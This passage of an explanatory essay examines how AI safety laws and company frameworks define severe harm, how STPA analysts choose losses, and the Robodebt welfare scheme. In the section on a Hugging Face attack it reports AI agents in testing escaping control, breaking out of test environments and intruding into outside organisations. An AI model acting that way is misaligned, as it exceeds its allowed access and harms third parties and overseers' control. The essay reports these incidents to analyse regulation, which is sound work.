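| Company thresholds for severe harm | No | No, but the attack is evidence of dangerous ability | Reassess the model and its safeguards |

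The last cell describes OpenAI's promise to take its findings to two safety committees under the Preparedness Framework, even though the actual damage was far below the framework's definition of severe harm. Under a framework based on a model's abilities, a small loss can count as a warning of a larger one, which it can't under a rule based on damage already done.

### Why the thresholds are high

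A high threshold makes sense if the aim is to prevent rare, very large losses. Suppose one danger has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing 100,000 people, and another kills 60 people a year, one at a time. The first is worse, because it kills 100 people a year on average. Yet there is a 99% chance it will kill nobody in the next ten years, while the second will kill about 600. A regulator who relied on reports of past deaths would almost certainly concentrate on the lesser danger.

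Lawsuits also work badly for such losses. A company can usually pay if a family sues over one death, but no company could pay for 100,000 deaths, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't give it enough reason to prevent them.

California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces the bill to SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 proposal to prevent the catastrophic harms "many experts have warned of". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argues that governments can't track these risks unless developers disclose what their systems can do and how they assess the danger. SB 53 says it aims to do this without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

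A narrow law can also leave other harms to other laws. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts RAISE with most state AI laws, which deal with matters such as bias and discrimination. The duties in the amended RAISE Act add to those under other laws and don't replace them. As with lift standards, this division is reasonable if somebody covers the remaining harms.

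### Deaths that never reach 50

The obvious objection is that many small harms can add up to more than one large one and still not count. Let h(i) be the number of people killed or seriously injured in incident i. Ignoring property damage, a law with California's threshold registers:

R = Σ h(i), over every incident i in which h(i) > 50

R would be 51 if a system killed 51 people in one incident of a kind the law covers, but zero if it contributed to 10,000 deaths, each in a separate incident, because the law doesn't add incidents together. Lowering the threshold from 100 deaths to 50 doesn't make those 10,000 deaths count.

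A small change in how a chatbot responds to people in distress could affect a great many of them without ever causing a single large incident. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With the 800 million weekly users it claimed that month, this is about 1.2 million people a week. ChatGPT may have helped many of these people, and the estimate doesn't show that it harmed them.

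Counting every death would not be a good solution either. At the worldwide suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 a year, about 72,000 of 800 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A regulator could not tell from that total whether the product was increasing or reducing suicides. It would need to compare similar people or versions of the product, and to examine individual conversations when there was a specific reason for concern.

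Adding a second measure alongside the catastrophic threshold seems the best answer, rather than greatly lowering the threshold. For example, a company could report how often its chatbot responds dangerously to users in crisis, both in tests and in actual use. As with robotaxis and school buses, a regulator could act on that rate without first proving that anyone had died.

### Other protection for chatbot users

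Some rules already cover these smaller harms. ZwillGen (2025) notes that states were considering separate bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York passed chatbot rules in 2025, separately from RAISE.

California also passed a companion-chatbot law, SB 243, which the governor signed about two weeks after SB 53. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, including referring users to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must report the number of these referrals each year. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The bill was already before the legislature when the Raines sued, so their case did not prompt it.

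Of the two California laws, SB 243 lets a single injured user sue, while SB 53 leaves its civil penalties to the attorney general. RAISE explicitly creates no right for private people to sue. Anyone harmed by a frontier model can still bring an ordinary claim, as the Raines did, but must prove that the company's fault or a defect in the product caused the harm.

State governments can also sue on behalf of the public. By November 2026, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press. The states say the chatbot hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI has replied that it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the model.

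Company policy has changed as well. OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls the next month. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. These tests can catch harm to one user at a time, which OpenAI's definition of severe harm excludes. But a company can drop or weaken its own tests more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

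### What changed after the attack

Existing European data-protection law can require a company to notify the authorities within 72 hours of a breach of personal data. This duty falls on the organisation responsible for the data, so in a case like the Hugging Face attack, the company that was attacked may have to report before the developer of the agents does.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, neither of which has a 50-death threshold. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight.

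IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that a public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. This cost-benefit test counts harm to businesses and internet users who have no contract with OpenAI. California also says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. At the $2,500 per violation the state requests, 80 violations would cost each defendant only $200,000, though a court could count violations differently. The state also wants an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which would probably matter more than the penalties.

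No court has ruled on these claims. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI has a point, since Anthropic has also disclosed that its models broke out of test environments and into three outside organisations, but the loss to the people affected is no smaller because other companies have the same problem.

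Before California sued OpenAI, the company's leaders had compared AI safeguards to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Seat belts protect the people in the car, but Hugging Face was a third party, like a pedestrian. OpenAI has since strengthened its test environments and the controls on its agents, which should help third parties too.

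In September, the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois safety laws asked companies to agree on a shared pace of development, with independent checks. They said such an agreement should not replace government action, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information". The amendment would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face without requiring deaths or $1 billion of damage. It might not cover someone whose account the agents used only to store files, because the agents may not have exposed any of that person's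 confidential information. It would not change how the law treats a chatbot user's death.

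## Choosing the losses when an AI system is analysed

The laws and company policies above define harm for AI systems in general, but anyone who analyses a particular system still has to decide which losses to look for. STPA seems well suited to this because it accepts any loss that matters to a stakeholder. But engineers have mostly used it for systems such as aircraft and power plants, where almost everyone agrees that a crash or an explosion is a loss. People agree much less about what counts as a loss in AI. If hiring software rejects good applicants, the company that sells it may call this a small loss of accuracy, while the applicants call it unfair.

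### Fourteen losses in three systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three systems to see what would have to change. The first, from the Netherlands, warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses linear regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted measurements. The second, from Canada, sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without anyone approving each dose. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. The third turns text into images, and artists use it to sketch storyboards for videos.

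Rismani and colleagues sorted the losses into three types. *Safety-critical* losses are the traditional ones, such as death, injury and damage to property or the environment. *Performance-related* losses occur when the system works less well than people expect, or when somebody loses money or reputation. *Sociotechnical* losses are other harms to people that come from their interaction with the technology.

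| System | Safety-critical | Performance-related | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Death or injury of the baby | Time, the doctor's reputation | Privacy |
| Insulin doses | Death or injury of the patient | Efficiency, money | Quality of life |
| Storyboards | None | Efficiency, quality, reputation | Creativity, diversity, accessibility |

If the analysts had counted only safety-critical losses, they would have had nothing to trace in the storyboard tool. Leveson's definition of loss already covered the wider list, so the list changes how people use STPA more than it changes the method.

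The wider list still leaves it unclear whether some people are covered. One hazard is that the storyboard tool helps spread false or harmful content. Rismani and colleagues trace this to the loss of quality and the loss of reputation, so a woman whose face appears in a false image is covered only if "reputation" includes hers.

Their guideline also has an example about COMPAS, a program that American judges use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The example lists four losses: the reputation of the company that makes COMPAS, justice, the judge's credibility, and privacy. The company and the judge each have their own entry, but the defendant's freedom has to fit under "justice".

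Whom Rismani consulted may explain some of this. For the storyboards, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 artists and experts on the models. For the two medical systems, she relied on developers, researchers and published work, and doesn't mention talking to patients or parents. The patients' lives are on both lists anyway, because any doctor or engineer would think of them. Parents might have added something less obvious, such as the distress a false alarm causes.

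### A boundary around development and use

In STPA, analysts draw a *system boundary* around the parts that someone on the project can control. Rismani and colleagues drew boundaries around the work of collecting data, building the model and using it, rather than around the model itself, because developers choose the data and the tests but have little control over what the model learns.

Where the analysts draw the system's boundary affects which losses they can explain. An audit of the sepsis model alone might find its accuracy acceptable, but a baby could still die because a doctor misunderstood an alert or trusted it too much. Such an audit would not cover the doctor's training or the hospital's rules. If the hospital requires doctors to follow the alerts, the program in effect controls the doctors, even though the developers describe it as advisory.

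With a general-purpose tool, the boundary of the analysis can also exclude victims. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague to analyse, so they drew the final boundary for the image tool around making and publishing a particular product, such as a storyboard. That makes the work manageable, but it leaves out a teenager who uses the same tool to make fake nude pictures of a classmate, and that use needs a separate analysis.

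### Who gets hurt in the incident records

Analysts don't have to think of every loss themselves. Rismani and colleagues recommend starting from existing lists of harms, such as the one that Renee Shelby and colleagues published in 2023. It has five categories:

- representational harms, which reinforce a group's low status
- allocative harms, which deprive people of money or opportunities
- quality-of-service harms, where a system works worse for some people than for others
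- interpersonal harms, such as harassment or a loss of privacy
- social system harms, such as the spread of misinformation

These categories cover kinds of damage, but analysts still have to work out who might suffer each kind, and they can look at past incidents to do so. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of AI systems allegedly harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. Its editors record the developer, the deployer and the injured party. They enter the injured party as free text, such as the name of a newspaper or a victim's family, which doesn't show whether that party was using the system.

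Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, read all 962 incidents in the database as of 10 March 2025 and sorted the victims into overlapping groups. Members of the public were among the victims in 39% of incidents, users in 35%, and vulnerable people, such as children or the poor, in 34%. "The public" means people harmed during parts of ordinary life they can't opt out of, such as walking down a street or dealing with a government office. People who met an AI system while doing something else, such as applying for a job, form a separate group called "participants".

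Other researchers have found very different proportions. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Most of these incidents harmed people who had not deliberately interacted with the system. The paper reports that an earlier study of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found that the vast majority harmed the person using it.

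Li and colleagues think the difference is real and comes from generative AI, which people often use to deceive or humiliate others. Malicious use played a part in 198 of their incidents, or about 40%. But the methods also differed. The earlier team had language models classify the incidents, while Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand and recorded at most two harms for each. If there were more than two, they kept the most severe, judging severity partly by the size of the group affected. This rule would tend to exclude harm to a single user before harm to "society".

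In Li and colleagues' data, users were most often harmed because a model stated something false as fact, while other people were mostly harmed by what a user did with the model. A developer who only makes the model more accurate will therefore mainly help its users.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has tried to make such records easier to compare. It counts an AI harm when an "entity" experiences harm or potential harm directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. It separates tangible harm, which others can observe and verify, from intangible harm. Its staff labelled nearly 300 incidents this way between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, according to CSET's notes. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* builds on CSET's categories and uses a language model to rate each incident in the database for 13 types of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic.

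These counts don't show how often AI harms each group, because they depend on what journalists report and on what volunteers and editors then enter, mostly from English-language media. They also miss harm that builds up slowly, such as lost jobs or a user's growing dependence on a chatbot. But analysts don't need rates to list losses, because one well-documented incident is enough to show that a certain kind of victim exists.

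### Asking people who neither build nor use the system

Asking more people is another way to find missing losses, but who they are matters a great deal. In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) adapted STPA to AI ethics by starting from users' requirements, and tried it on software that shortlists job applicants. Their seven stakeholder groups include suppliers, regulators and users, but not applicants. They define users as people who rely on the AI to inform their decisions, which here means the recruiters. Applicants get some protection because freedom from gender bias is one of the example requirements, but an applicant whose CV the software misreads is protected only if recruiters care about that kind of mistake.

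*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026) reports a study that brought in outsiders. The researchers, at Delft University of Technology, worked with a Dutch city that keeps an *algorithm register*, a public list of the algorithms it uses. They chose one entry, Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare by applying written legal rules, without learning from data.

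Four of the study's eight participants worked for the city. The other four were *indirect stakeholders*, who have no part in running Avola but deal with its effects on residents. Two of them worked for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, and two for civil society organisations concerned with digital rights and open government.

The researchers drew a rough map of Avola and the bodies that oversee it, based mainly on the register. They then held two three-hour workshops, one for city staff and one for the outsiders. Six of the eight people attended. The participants worked through 11 questions and wrote on large printed copies of the map, first alone and then together.

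Each group added different things:

- City staff added the politicians who commission the system and approve it.
- Civil society staff added ways to complain, including the data protection authority and the courts. They also asked what Avola's error reports contained and what anyone did about them.
- Ombudsman staff added the least, mainly counsellors and youth organisations that residents could turn to. One of them pointed out that the conversation between resident and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

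The researchers merged the maps and carried out the STPA themselves. Three of their losses are the denial of benefits, a decline in the system's performance, and a resident's inability to contest a decision. The question about error reports turned out to be important because the city didn't track error rates. The researchers learned this when they obtained the city's assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights; the register had disclosed only that the assessment existed. In it, the city wrote that mistakes were "so marginal that no number can be attached". If staff also handle complaints one at a time, nobody may notice that many residents have the same problem.

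The study is small, and no welfare applicants, caseworkers or developers took part. De Troya and colleagues chose intermediaries because residents often need expert help to make their case. More seriously, the participants mapped the system but did not choose the losses. The ombudsman's staff found the map foreign to how they work, because they think about how a decision affects a person. They might have contributed much more to the list of losses, since residents tell them about the harm a wrong decision does.

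### A welfare check with one loss or two

Suppose an agency wants software to check past welfare payments against tax records. The amounts and the benefit rule are invented. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing.

The tax office knows only that she earned A$26,000 that year. The software divides this by 26 and gets A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no job. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, on that income she should have received only A$200 a fortnight. The software therefore bills her for 13 × A$400, or A$5,200.

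The table shows what an STPA team would write if "overpayment" were the only loss, and what the team would add if "wrongful debt" were also listed.

| Step | Loss: overpayment | Added loss: wrongful debt |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The agency doesn't notice that someone earned more than they reported | The agency demands money without evidence that the person owes it |
| Constraint | It must compare reported income with tax records | It must establish the person's income for each fortnight before demanding money |
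| Unsafe control action | The software sends no demand to someone who received too much | The software sends a demand to someone who owes nothing |
| Loss scenario | A recipient hides a second job | A recipient worked for half the year, and the software spreads her pay over all of it |
| Requirement | Flag every mismatch between the two records | Obtain payslips or the employer's records, and never treat silence as agreement |

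If the analysis includes only the first loss, the demand for A$5,200 leads to no hazard. It may even count as a success, because if she pays, the agency will record the money as a recovered overpayment. The software's results therefore look better when it charges more innocent people.

### Robodebt

Australia ran a scheme much like this, known as Robodebt. According to Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, it relied on algorithms to identify overpayments of income support. It was a simple automated calculation, not machine learning. From 2015, the government compared the income people had reported with tax office data and averaged the annual figure, as in the example. People then had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

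According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Doyle, 2023), a speech by a member of the Labor government that set up the inquiry, puts the debts unlawfully demanded at just under A$1.8 billion. More than 400,000 people received a demand. An analyst who counted only the money collected would leave out people who spent months fighting a demand and never paid.

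The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including one to design policies around the people they are meant to serve. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* quotes the commission's remark on "how little thought was given to how it would affect welfare recipients". This comes close to saying that the designers left harm to recipients out of the losses they considered.

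The government had many chances to add it. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's report. In 2017, a member of the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions began ruling that averaged income didn't prove a debt. The government did not appeal. The rulings were unpublished and applied only to the people who had complained, so the software kept averaging everyone else's income. De Troya and colleagues worried that with Avola, too, a complaint might correct one decision without correcting the system.

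The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accuses earlier ministers of dismissing concerns from victims, public servants, community organisations and lawyers. This accusation comes from their political opponents, but it is consistent with the dates above. barnoldlaw (2023), in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, notes that the Commission also strongly criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office. Intermediaries can therefore fail the people they are supposed to speak for, which is a reason to consult some of those people directly.

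One more line in a table probably would not have prevented all this. Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, points out that the scheme was known from the beginning to be inconsistent with social security law, and officials who can ignore legal advice can also ignore a hazard analysis. A written list would mainly have made the omission easier for others to find.

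Even an agency that cared only about money would have had reason to count wrongful debts as losses. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the next year the government agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, including refunds.

### The case against a long list

Each added loss creates more work and may draw attention away from the worst ones. The sepsis system's list includes both a baby's death and damage to a doctor's reputation, and a team short of time could work on the less serious one. Rismani and colleagues' guideline is to list four to six losses and never more than ten. The list for an AI system with many kinds of victim could easily exceed ten.

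Reducing one loss can also increase another. Suppose an agency checks 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 were overpaid. Averaging finds 900 of them but also charges 2,000 people who owe nothing. Checking payslips finds 600 and wrongly charges 50. If a missed overpayment counts as a loss of 1 and a wrongful debt as a loss of w, the total loss is 100 + 2,000w for averaging and 400 + 50w for payslips. Averaging is better only if a wrongful debt is less than about 15% as bad as a missed overpayment.

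The agency can't avoid this conflict by listing only overpayments, because it would then be setting w to zero, as the car maker did by leaving out pedestrians.

One reply to the objection is to rank the losses, which STPA allows. The sepsis team can put the baby's life first and deal with the doctor's reputation if there is time. Ranking works well when one loss is obviously worse, but it doesn't help much when the team has to weigh 300 missed overpayments against 1,950 wrongful debts. Whoever does the ranking may also put their own losses near the top.

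Another option is to give each loss its own constraint, which removes the need for a common unit. The agency could forbid staff to demand repayment without evidence for each fortnight, and then recover as much as it can within that rule. This protects people who owe nothing, however much money averaging would bring in. But 300 more overpayments would go unrecovered, and taxpayers may reasonably complain about that.

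Analysts can also keep a list short by wording the losses more broadly. "Someone receives or repays an amount other than the law provides" covers both overpayments and wrongful debts. The agency would then have to count the two kinds of error separately, or they would partly cancel out in the total.

If the analysts still have to leave something off the list, they can record the exclusion, as the STPA handbook advises. Rismani and colleagues argue that listing losses first makes an omission visible and open to challenge, but that is true only if people outside the project can see the list. If the agency writes that it excluded wrongful debts because recipients can appeal, an ombudsman can ask how many people appeal, how many win, and whether anyone changes the software afterwards. A city could publish its losses and exclusions in its algorithm register, where residents could read them without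 filing a freedom of information request.
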